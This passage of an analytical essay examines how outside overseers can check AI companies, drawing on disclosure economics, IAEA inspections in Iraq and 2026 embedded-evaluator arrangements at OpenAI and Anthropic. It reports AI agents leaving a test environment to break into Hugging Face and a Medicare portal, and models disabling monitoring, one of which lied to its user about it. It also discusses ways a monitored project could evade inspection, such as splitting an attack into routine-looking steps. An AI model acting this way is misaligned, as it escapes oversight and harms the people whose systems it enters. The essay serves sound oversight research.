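This test doesn't make the panel's decisions more accurate. If the panel had rejected all 100 models without testing, it would have been right about the 70 violators and wrong about the 30 compliant models. With the project's test, it correctly approves the 30 compliant models and rejects 40 violators, but wrongly approves the other 30 violators. It is right about 70 models either way, but the test replaces 30 wrong rejections with 30 wrong approvals. If a wrong approval is worse than a wrong rejection, the panel should set a higher threshold for approval.

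A higher threshold reduces the number of violators approved. If the panel required 90 percent confidence, the project could get at most about 33 approvals out of 100 (30 divided by 0.9), and only three or four of those would be for violators.

So it matters who designs the test, even when nobody lies and the overseers can't be persuaded to change their judgment. Even if the panel read every result and checked every calculation, it would still approve 30 violators. To avoid this, it would have to choose the test itself, or at least reject a test that too many violators could pass.

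Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can't hide or distort a result once he has it. A real organization might run several tests privately and report only the one it liked best. The panel would again have to guess what the organization had withheld.

### Nuclear inspections in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) learned in Iraq that an accurate declaration can leave out a lot. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. The agency's standard agreement, published in 1972 as INFCIRC/153, requires a country to declare its nuclear material. Inspectors then check the accounts and measure the material to make sure none is missing.

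In principle, the agreement covered all of a country's nuclear material, declared or not. But during routine inspections, inspectors could visit only agreed points at declared facilities. The agency could request a "special inspection" elsewhere, though before 1991 it hadn't used this power to look for secret sites.

Iraq's agreement took effect in 1972. Inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad and accounted for the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the inspectors didn't visit.

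The programme came to light after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991, UN Security Council Resolution 687 gave the IAEA the job of finding and dismantling any nuclear weapons work, with access well beyond declared sites. Iraq's first declarations under the resolution left out its enrichment programme. A defector and foreign intelligence agencies helped the inspectors decide where to look. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site they had come to inspect, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the enrichment programme in July.

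The IAEA now distinguishes between the correctness of a declaration and its completeness. Before 1991 it mostly checked correctness. Inspectors could also infer little from Iraq's silence about enrichment, for the reason Dye's model suggests. Most countries have no secret enrichment programme to declare, so a country that does have one looks much like the rest if it says nothing.

In 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, to help inspectors judge whether a country's declarations are complete. It binds only the countries that accept it. They must declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and research on the nuclear fuel cycle that doesn't use nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, often 24 hours or less, and can take environmental samples there. To hide an enrichment plant, a country under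 the protocol must also hide the suppliers and research behind it and keep all of its declarations consistent.

Enriching uranium tends to leave particles that nuclear inspectors can collect by wiping a surface with a cloth. A large AI data center is also hard to hide, because it uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat. But a secret loyalty inside a declared model leaves no such trace, so inspectors would have to find it in the model or its training records.

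### How superhuman AI would change the assumptions

If the panel knew how biased the project was, superhuman AI wouldn't help the project much with claims that nobody can check, because the number of credible messages depends on the bias, however clever the project is. But the panel might be wrong about the bias. Suppose it thinks the project wants 0.1 more freedom than is safe, when the project really wants 0.4 more. The panel will grant 0.15 if the project reports "low" and 0.65 if it reports "high". With a bias of 0.4, the project prefers 0.65 almost regardless of how safe the model is, so it will always report "high". The panel will then grant 0.65 every time, although the model's average safety is only 0.5.

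Over many reports, a panel would notice if "low" came up too rarely, since it expects that answer in about three out of ten. But an AI that could forecast the panel's suspicions would know when the project needed to admit to something and which admission would harm the project least.

Superhuman AI would most weaken the assumption that overseers know what the organization knows. Inspectors today can often guess which tests a competent company has run because they or their advisers have worked in the same industry. They couldn't do this if AI agents had invented the tests and were doing research well ahead of anything outside the project. In the safety-test example, if the panel's confidence that a score exists falls from 15 in 16 to 1 in 2, the highest score the project can hide rises from 20 to about 41.

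The number of facts would grow too. The invented project's agents make about three billion decisions between sittings of the assembly, so the panel is much more like Milgrom's buyer who can take in only a few facts than his buyer who can take in everything. This is one reason it matters whether outsiders get to choose what they see at an AI company.

Better forecasts would also help the project design tests. To get 60 approvals out of 100, it has to know that the panel approves at exactly 50 percent confidence. If the threshold were 55 percent, a test that left the panel 50 percent sure would win no approvals. A project unsure of the threshold might therefore aim for 60 percent confidence, which would get it 50 approvals, 20 of them for violators. An AI that could predict the panel's judgment precisely would let the project aim for exactly the threshold and get 10 more violators approved.

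The project might even be able to predict how a particular model would do on every available test. It could then choose a test that each model was sure to pass and report the results honestly. All 100 models would pass, so a pass would give the panel no information about a model. If the panel took the passes for ordinary evidence, it might approve all 100. If it understood how the tests had been chosen, it would go back to its original estimate of 30 percent and approve none. The panel would do better to choose the tests itself and keep them secret until the project ran them, but it would have to know enough about the models to choose good tests.

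## What do outsiders get to see of AI companies today?

An inspection panel would need to know the project's models well to choose good tests, and it could learn about them only if the project gave it access. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began giving outside researchers access to unreleased models, internal records and some staff. These arrangements are the closest thing so far to a test of overseers who depend on the organization they oversee.

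The outside researchers are in the same basic position as the invented panel, because the company has the facts and decides how much to share. The test is still imperfect. The researchers can't impose consequences on anyone, so by Bovens's definition they don't hold the companies to account. The companies' AI also isn't superhuman at most of the work the researchers do.

### A few days before release

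Outside evaluators have usually seen a model only briefly, shortly before its release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* gives the example of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with a model called Astra. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its plans to fit five days but got only four.

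A check just before release also misses whatever happens earlier. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise, a group of OpenAI's AI agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An inspection of the finished product would have come too late to catch this. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that many safety researchers think outsiders stationed permanently at OpenAI could have prevented it. Nobody can know that, but outsiders would at least have had a chance to notice. The outside investigation came afterwards and involved six days on site (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

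### Three weeks inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a longer visit from July 21 to August 11. The two were there to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. CNA reports that they could read internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. The researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

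The researchers found flaws in the monitoring. OpenAI later said it had fixed all the flaws that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

After METR and Redwood evaluated its monitoring system, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while everyone else got a broad summary on October 22, ten weeks after the visit ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from it, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* adds that they had not meant the pilot to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public, so it would be unfair to call the pilot a failure on that ground.

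The pilot is good evidence that deep access is useful, because two outsiders found problems that were new to the company in only three weeks. METR had a similar result in March, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring.

The pilot was much less useful to anyone who wanted to check on OpenAI. A legislator reading the summary in October had only OpenAI's word that the fixes worked. The findings were also out of date by then, because the researchers had assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before July 21, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the assessment.

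### The November agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations that would supply embedded assessors, meaning outside evaluators who work inside an AI company with access to its internal models, records and staff. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) shows how much the terms differ among the agreements.

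| Assessor | What it examines | Main condition | Does OpenAI pay it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | OpenAI agrees to the questions, models and periods | Yes |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers | Yes |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within that run | No, but it may accept computing credits |
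| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are good enough | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers it can use | No, but it may accept computing credits |

METR has the most freedom to investigate. It can decide what to look for and which experiments to try in the chosen run of reinforcement learning, a process in which an AI system learns by trial and error from rewards. Within that run, OpenAI therefore doesn't have the advantage that the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model gets from choosing the tests. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, which Mother Jones quotes, that the assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October.

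Apollo, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months, has to assess four claims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them from the announcement. "Subversion" here means covertly working against the developers' intentions:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
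- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

To assess the first claim, Apollo needs to see how OpenAI trained the models. John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, explains in TecnoAndroid that a model may do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down because the developer trained it for such tests, and that only someone with the training data can tell. OpenAI is giving Apollo relevant training data, training run records, and checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training).

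The third claim is harder to verify because it requires showing that something never happened. Apollo can search the records it receives, but these cover only the models and periods it has agreed on with OpenAI. Like the nuclear inspectors in Iraq before 1991, it can say little about anything else.

OpenAI can also withhold information within the agreed scope, but only because of technical infeasibility, security risks or the need to protect intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI promised not to withhold anything merely because it was unfavorable. Mother Jones lists the three reasons but omits the promise, which makes the terms look worse than they are.

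But Apollo would find it hard to tell whether OpenAI was keeping this promise. The details of a training method could be both embarrassing and valuable to competitors. If OpenAI withheld them as intellectual property, Apollo couldn't show that embarrassment was the real reason, because it wouldn't have seen them. Like the investors in Dye's model, it couldn't rule out an innocent explanation.

#### Interviews, redactions and disputes

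OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else brings Apollo confidential information relevant to its work, Apollo has to stop the exchange and go through OpenAI. This makes Apollo a poor choice for an employee who wants to report a problem without the company knowing.

Apollo will publish two reports that set out its methods, its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

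A stricter rule covers what Apollo learns by talking to employees. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a safety check. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this, or look for the missing check in the records. If OpenAI declined and the records were inconclusive, Apollo couldn't report what she said. It could only report that OpenAI had refused an attestation and explain how this limited its conclusions.

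That still improves on the summer pilot, because readers will know that OpenAI has kept something back. They probably won't assume the worst, as Milgrom's buyer would, because they know that companies have ordinary reasons for keeping secrets and they can't see what the refusal was about.

Apollo's main recourse in a dispute is therefore to publicize it. OpenAI has also said that its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees these matters for the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the full reports and can speak to the assessors directly. The committee could use evidence the public never sees to press for changes. But it is part of OpenAI, so its access doesn't help a regulator or a parliament.

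#### Who depends on whom

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, and OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to improve their models. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. This suggests Goodfire values its independence, though its work may still be closer to helping OpenAI than overseeing it.

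An evaluator can depend on AI companies even if they don't pay it. METR takes no payment from AI companies or their staff, but NPR quotes METR's disclosure that access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". An evaluator that published something a company disliked might get worse access next time. Some of METR's staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies.

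### "Employee-like access"

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embed outside evaluators and promised them "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The November terms fall well short of that, because employees can normally talk to colleagues without first checking whether the company has approved the conversation.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message each other. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

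The investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied heavily on employees' emails and meeting minutes, shows why messages matter. An assessor who saw only the final technical documents, and spoke only to people Boeing had picked, might never have learned why Boeing played down how new its MCAS flight-control software was.

Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step but asked for more than it got. It argues that a truly independent evaluation needs the access an employee has, along with any relevant records the developer would prefer to hide. It also thinks evaluators should be able to share their results with a suitable outside audience even if the developer objects.

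"Employee-like" is a vague standard, because most employees see only part of what their company does. METR was more precise in October, when it said that researchers running independent experiments should ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that "an employee studying similar questions would typically have". By that measure, an assessor looking for misbehavior during training would need whatever OpenAI's own researchers use to look for it, but not the company's sales figures.

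OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. In its announcement, OpenAI also argued that the access needed depends on the investigation, since some investigations require long periods on site with sensitive systems and others can work from public documents.

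AI companies also worry that evaluators could take their secrets to rivals, as Reuters reported in October. This concern is reasonable because only a few dozen organizations do this work, and METR has worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they didn't reach any sensitive information.

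The risk of leaks is a good reason to make assessors use company devices and to remove trade secrets from their reports. It is a weaker reason to let OpenAI choose whom they interview, because assessors could agree to keep what they hear confidential, as OpenAI's employees do, and then interview anyone at the company.

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI has started the program with credible partners and without being forced to, but he concludes that the company hasn't kept Altman's pledge. He points out that OpenAI didn't mention the pledge and instead linked the program to a weaker promise, the White House Accord. The accord is a voluntary agreement that OpenAI and five other companies signed in late September. It commits them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and the November program may well satisfy that. OpenAI calls the program a first phase, so it could still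 widen access later.

Even with better access, nobody would know how well test results predict an AI's behavior in other settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the settings where researchers got them. But he thinks there is strong evidence that when current AI systems cheat on a task, they don't do so to serve a very long-term goal.

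### What Anthropic has done about its pledge

Anthropic was quicker than OpenAI to name an evaluator. In mid-September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will have employee-like access. In November, TecnoAndroid nonetheless described OpenAI as apparently the first company to put embedded evaluation into practice.

Accenture already has a business relationship with a different part of Anthropic, under which it encourages companies to adopt Anthropic's AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in Anthropic's reputation. NPR found no mention of this possible conflict of interest in the two companies' press releases. Anthropic did not answer NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

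Banks and manufacturers have long had the same difficulty with auditors who also sell them other services. It is worse in AI because few people are qualified. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety consultant who used to work in nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had dealings with the companies. An overseer who hired only people with no ties to the companies might find nobody competent.

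Anthropic has also let METR review parts of its risk reports, most recently in October and November. METR could hardly have worked out from published material how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, a finding that alarmed many people in the field. The public can therefore learn something important through voluntary access, at least when the company is willing to release it.

### What a parliament saw

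Members of parliament are much further from the evidence than an embedded assessor is. In June 2026 OpenAI's AI intruded into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI knew about the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on September 10. A parliamentary hearing followed on October 6. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website among the incidents that companies admitted to after the attack on Hugging Face.

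A parliament can be months late in responding to an incident. OpenAI told the government about the intrusion at least ten weeks after it happened, having known for at least ten days and perhaps as long as 40. Parliament then moved fairly fast and held its hearing less than four weeks later, but by that time at least fourteen weeks had passed since the intrusion. Most of the delay came before the government knew, when legislators had no reason to ask.

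Embedded assessors might have shortened that delay if they had found the intrusion in OpenAI's records before OpenAI did. They wouldn't necessarily have shortened the time between OpenAI's discovery and Australia's. To do that, a government would need to require companies to report such intrusions within a fixed number of days and penalize those that didn't.

The case is close to what members of a joint AI project would fear most, that the project's AI might get into their own governments' systems. The hypothetical assembly meets only four times a year, so it could easily hear about an intrusion three months late. It might never hear about one if the AI could hack without leaving a trace and the project kept quiet.

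### Powers to compel answers

OpenAI and Anthropic could end most of these arrangements at any time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Some governments already have powers that don't depend on a company's goodwill.

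Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to demand documents and information from makers of general-purpose AI models. If a company refuses, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't require companies to use outside evaluators, although NPR notes that it recommends this for large developers.

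A penalty for false answers can make a company's reports much more informative. Without one, a company can say anything, and outsiders learn only as much as they would in Crawford and Sobel's model. If the penalty is large enough to deter lying, the company is more like Grossman's seller, who can be vague but can't lie. The Commission can then ask a precise question and treat a vague answer as a warning. But it still has to think of the question, and it couldn't have asked OpenAI about an intrusion into an Australian health portal unless something had led it to suspect one. It would also struggle to prove that an answer was incomplete if only the company had the missing records.

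Illinois has a law on audits of AI developers. A company can't cancel a compulsory audit because it dislikes the auditor's questions. But auditors compare what a company does with a written standard, so an audit's value depends heavily on who writes that standard. If auditors use the company's own safety policy, even an excellent audit can show only that the company kept the promises it chose to make. Similarly, Boeing and the FAA could both say the 737 MAX had complied with the rules.

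California took OpenAI to court in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that OpenAI has a culture of putting growth and fast development ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these allegations.

Whatever the outcome, a lawsuit can give the state access that OpenAI's assessors don't have. Each side can normally demand relevant documents from the other, including internal messages, and question witnesses under oath. OpenAI can object to a request, but a judge decides whether the objection is good enough. If OpenAI refuses a request from Apollo, Apollo can only tell its readers about the refusal.

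Lawsuits are slow, though, and they usually begin after something has gone wrong. A judge may keep sensitive documents confidential, and the two sides may settle before a trial makes much of the evidence public. While a case proceeds, the company can keep training new models, so the court may end up studying systems no longer in use.

Regulators and courts also need people who can understand what a company hands over. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, which would combine an assessor's skills with a government's power to require access. But the Commission would have to find those experts in the same small field, where many of the best candidates have worked for AI companies or hope to keep working with them.

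## Do inspections and complaints still work when AI does the work?

An oversight body that is short of experts can send them out to look for violations (police-patrol oversight) or keep them for investigating complaints (fire-alarm oversight). McCubbins and Schwartz introduced these terms in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) to explain why the US Congress seemed to do so little oversight. They argued that Congress had good reasons to prefer fire-alarm oversight, though critics saw the lack of routine inspection as neglect.

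A legislator who inspects agencies' decisions herself spends most of her time on ones that turn out to be fine. She can examine only a small sample, so she misses many of the bad ones, and voters won't thank her for fixing a problem they never noticed. If she waits for complaints instead, the people harmed look for the problems at their own expense, and she gets the credit for helping them. So Congress gives citizens and interest groups ways to learn what agencies are doing and to object, such as hearings and lawsuits.

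Congress also patrols. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) cite several studies in which committees spent considerable resources monitoring agencies, and they note that committees often do this in response to an alarm.

Inspectors need access to what the organization does, time to examine it and enough knowledge to recognize a violation. A complaint system needs someone who notices the harm, understands what caused it, can report it safely and can convince the overseers in time for them to act.

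### When a complaint is worth believing

Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, worked out when a legislature can learn from people who complain, even though they may be lying. In their model, an agency proposes a new policy, and the legislature must accept it or keep the old one without knowing what the new one would do. An informed outsider (the alarm) tells the legislature whether the new policy would be better or worse for it. A third party may then reveal the truth, in which case an outsider who lied is penalized. The legislature can also spend resources to investigate for itself.

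Four things help the legislature learn from the alarm:

- Liars face a penalty.
- Someone who knows the facts has visibly done something costly.
- The alarm probably wants the same outcome as the legislature.
- Someone else may verify the claim.

Outside a few extreme cases, none of these conditions is necessary or sufficient on its own. But if all four are missing, the legislature learns nothing from the complaint. If it also lacks the resources to investigate, it effectively gives up control of any decision it delegates to the agency.

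Suppose a rival company would gain $10 million if the hypothetical panel believed its false complaint about the AI project, but would gain nothing and pay $100 million if the lie were exposed. Lying is profitable on average if the chance of exposure is below about 9 percent. Exposure is less likely when outsiders can't follow the project's work, so the panel has to give less weight to all complaints, including honest ones.

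A complaint is more believable when the person making it sacrifices something, because few people would give up a good job over a claim they knew was false. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes how an Anthropic researcher resigned with dire warnings about AI, partly because of the attack on Hugging Face, and got the attention of lawmakers. AI works against this safeguard by making complaints easy to produce, so anyone who wanted to bury a real complaint could generate thousands of detailed false ones in an afternoon.

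### Staff who could refuse or report

Farmers notice when an agency stops paying a subsidy, but a joint AI project could break its rules for a long time, for example by training a forbidden model, without affecting anyone outside it. Even a government may not notice an intrusion into its own systems. The Australian government learned about the intrusion at Medicare from OpenAI. The project's own staff would therefore usually have to raise the alarm.

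Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how AI could let a leader do without people who might refuse an illegal order or report it. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and engineers, but if AI can do their jobs, he can replace them with systems that obey only him. He could then develop weapons, for example, without employing anyone who might blow the whistle.

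Forethought expects pressure to make AI follow the law, especially in armies and governments, so it doesn't expect AI to be this obedient by default. But leaders have reasons to want obedient systems and the authority to push for them, and in a crisis few people may object.

It's also hard to specify when an AI should refuse. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask to add ethical limits, but management successfully argues that these would harm productivity. The system then carries out legal but unethical instructions that an engineer might have refused or reported.

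The staff who remain may also see less. Forethought expects companies to restrict access to their most powerful models as the models become more dangerous, but chief executives could demand unrestricted, unmonitored use.

The full argument requires AI much better than today's. At Anthropic, people still supervise the work that Claude leads. But violations become less likely to be reported long before AI replaces every employee. Suppose that everyone who knows about a violation has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is 99.4 percent if 100 people know, but only 22.6 percent if 5 do.

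But colleagues don't decide independently whether to report. As far as the House committee could tell, none of Boeing's authorized representatives who knew about the MCAS simulator test told the FAA. They all worked for the same company under the same pressures. If fear of dismissal cut each person's chance of reporting from 5 percent to 1 percent, the chance of at least one report would fall to about 63 percent in a group of 100 and about 5 percent in a group of five.

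### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was investigating the attack from outside.

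OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on sensitive information. In its October 9 statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said that the breach went beyond what the three had described and that the decision to fire them was "not about raising safety concerns". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't disclose the specific reasons.

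Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set their messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. OpenAI fired them a week later.

The three dispute this account, and each describes a different reason for the dismissal:

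- Korbak says OpenAI told him that it was because of how he communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing. Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.
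- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company gave her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it.

Safety researchers fired by OpenAI say in a joint letter that they kept board members and senior executives informed about their outside contacts, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

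The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but security-conscious people also use them routinely, and deleted messages can't support either side. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping its designs secret, as does Anthropic, which kept model architectures off limits when it agreed in October to give METR employee-like access.

But Anthropic's agreement is clearer for employees. Hindustan Times reports that under it, employees are told to share information with METR except in certain categories, so they know in advance what they may say. OpenAI's employees know that three colleagues lost their jobs, but those who have seen only the public statements don't know what the three did wrong. They might keep quiet even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. Wang wrote on X that she feared employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors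 what's really going on", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. No public evidence shows how many employees are afraid to talk.

The three also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR, but METR was one of the four assessors OpenAI announced in November.

An oversight body could make employees safer by taking reports directly, under a law that protects employees who report, as US inspectors general do. It would also need the power to see a company's evidence in a dispute like this one. But a protected employee risks less by reporting, so by Lupia and McCubbins's reasoning the report is less convincing on its own, and the overseers have to rely more on verifying it.

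### AI systems as whistleblowers

If AI replaces the staff, it could perhaps also report violations. Agents would see much of what employees used to see, and they have no salary to lose. Forethought recommends something more limited, that AI systems follow the law and that those doing AI research refuse to help anyone evade security or insert secret loyalties. People outside the organization might not learn of a refusal, because the leader could retrain the system or use another one. An agent that reported violations would also notify the panel.

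Some of these messages would be wrong. The invented project's agents make three billion decisions between sittings of the assembly. If they mistakenly reported one in a million, the panel would receive 3,000 false reports, or 100 for each inspector. If there were also 10 real violations and the agents reported every one, about one report in 300 would be true.

Better training might reduce the errors, but agents often lack context. An agent that probes a government's network may not know whether the government has asked for a security test. Someone could also deliberately trigger false reports by showing agents forged evidence. If each report cited the records behind it, inspectors could quickly dismiss many of the false ones.

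The project's control over the agents' training would be harder to deal with. The project could show the agents simulated violations and retrain them until they stopped reporting. If all 30,000 agents were copies of one model, a single change could silence them all, whereas 100 employees can each decide whether to report. The panel also couldn't assume that the agents shared its goals, and it would have no obvious way to penalize an agent for lying.

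The panel could test the agents by planting violations and checking whether the agents reported them. This would work only if the panel tested the same model that the project used, and if the model couldn't tell a planted violation from a real one. The agents' reports would be more trustworthy if someone outside the project had a say in their training.

### Reading what the AI did

AI probably helps inspections more than it helps complaints. When two employees agree on something in a corridor, they leave nothing for an inspector to read. AI agents do much of their work by exchanging text with each other and with computer systems, and the organization can record all of it. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which researchers call a chain of thought. According to KJZZ, OpenAI has been reviewing what its agents did since the summer of 2026 and notifying organizations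 whose systems they affected. This is a form of inspection, although OpenAI is inspecting itself.

Human inspectors could not read all three billion of the invented project's logged actions. If each inspector read one a minute for eight hours a day, the whole panel would read about 860,000 in the roughly 60 working days between sittings, or about 0.03 percent of the total. AI could read them all, which would remove much of the effort that made patrols unattractive to Congress.

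Logs can be incomplete, though. According to The Hans India, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring during a task. In one, GPT-6 Astra reportedly lied to the user about it. And if the project's director could use its models without monitoring, as Forethought fears, her requests would not be logged. The panel would need logs that neither the agents nor the director could edit or switch off. It could also compare the logs with how much computing the project used, since a large gap would suggest unrecorded work.

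### Coverage and recognition

Even a complete log is useful only if the reader can recognize a violation in it. Lupia and McCubbins assume for simplicity that a legislature that investigates learns the truth. An inspector facing superhuman AI couldn't count on that. It therefore helps to distinguish coverage, the share of the organization's actions that overseers examine, from recognition, the chance that they identify a violation when they examine it.

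Suppose the project's log contains a million actions, 10 of which are violations. The panel reads a random share *c* of the log and recognizes each violation it reads with probability *r*, so it finds any particular violation with probability *cr* and misses it with probability 1 − *cr*. If detections are independent, the panel misses all 10 with probability (1 − *cr*)¹⁰ and finds at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *cr*)¹⁰.

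| Share of the log read | Panel recognizes every violation it reads | Recognizes 20% | Recognizes 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 97.2% | 46.1% | 5.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 89.3% | 18.3% |

If the panel recognizes every violation it reads, it doesn't have to read the whole log. Reading 30 percent of the log instead of 1 percent raises its chance of finding a violation from 9.6 percent to 97.2 percent. If it recognizes only 2 percent of the violations it reads, it will probably find none even when it reads the whole log.

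Coverage and recognition matter equally in this formula. Reading everything and recognizing 2 percent of violations is as good as reading 2 percent of the material and recognizing every violation in it. AI makes it easier to read everything, but overseers recognize fewer violations when the project is more capable than they are, and a large enough gap in capability could cancel the whole benefit.

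The recognition rates in the table are invented, and real ones would depend on the violation. If the logs contained explicit instructions to read a member government's email, AI that searched them would greatly help the panel. But the project's AI might split an attack on that government's network into hundreds of steps that each look like routine maintenance. The panel could then read every step without recognizing the attack.

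Chains of thought help with recognition because they can reveal what a step is for. If agents stopped reasoning in readable text, the panel could still read all of their actions but would lose some of its best evidence about what those actions were for. This was part of what worried the dismissed OpenAI researchers. According to Hindustan Times, they had warned inside the company about possible new model designs that might be more capable but harder to understand or control.

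The 18.3 percent figure is also optimistic because it assumes that the panel's chance of detecting each violation is independent of the others. If the project hid all 10 violations with the same trick, the panel would probably recognize all of them or none, and its chance of finding any would be only 2 percent. For the same reason, the panel might not do better over time. With 10 new violations each quarter, it would have a 55 percent chance of finding at least one within a year if detection were independent, but its chance would stay close to 2 percent if it had the same blind spot every quarter. The project might also be able to predict when the panel would look.

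A good warning can help inspectors recognize a problem by telling them where to look and what to look for, as a defector did in Iraq. The panel could leave routine reading to AI and save its human experts for following up on such warnings. But a project that had replaced most of its staff would have few people left to give them.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Legislators can wait for complaints because they can usually put things right afterwards by changing a rule, compensating people or pressing for an official's dismissal. After two crashes of the same Boeing model, regulators could still ground it and prevent a third.

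Some violations would leave overseers much less able to respond. If the project published a dangerous model, nobody could recall all the copies. The invented assembly meets every three months, so it would probably meet too late to stop a violation that became irreversible within two weeks.

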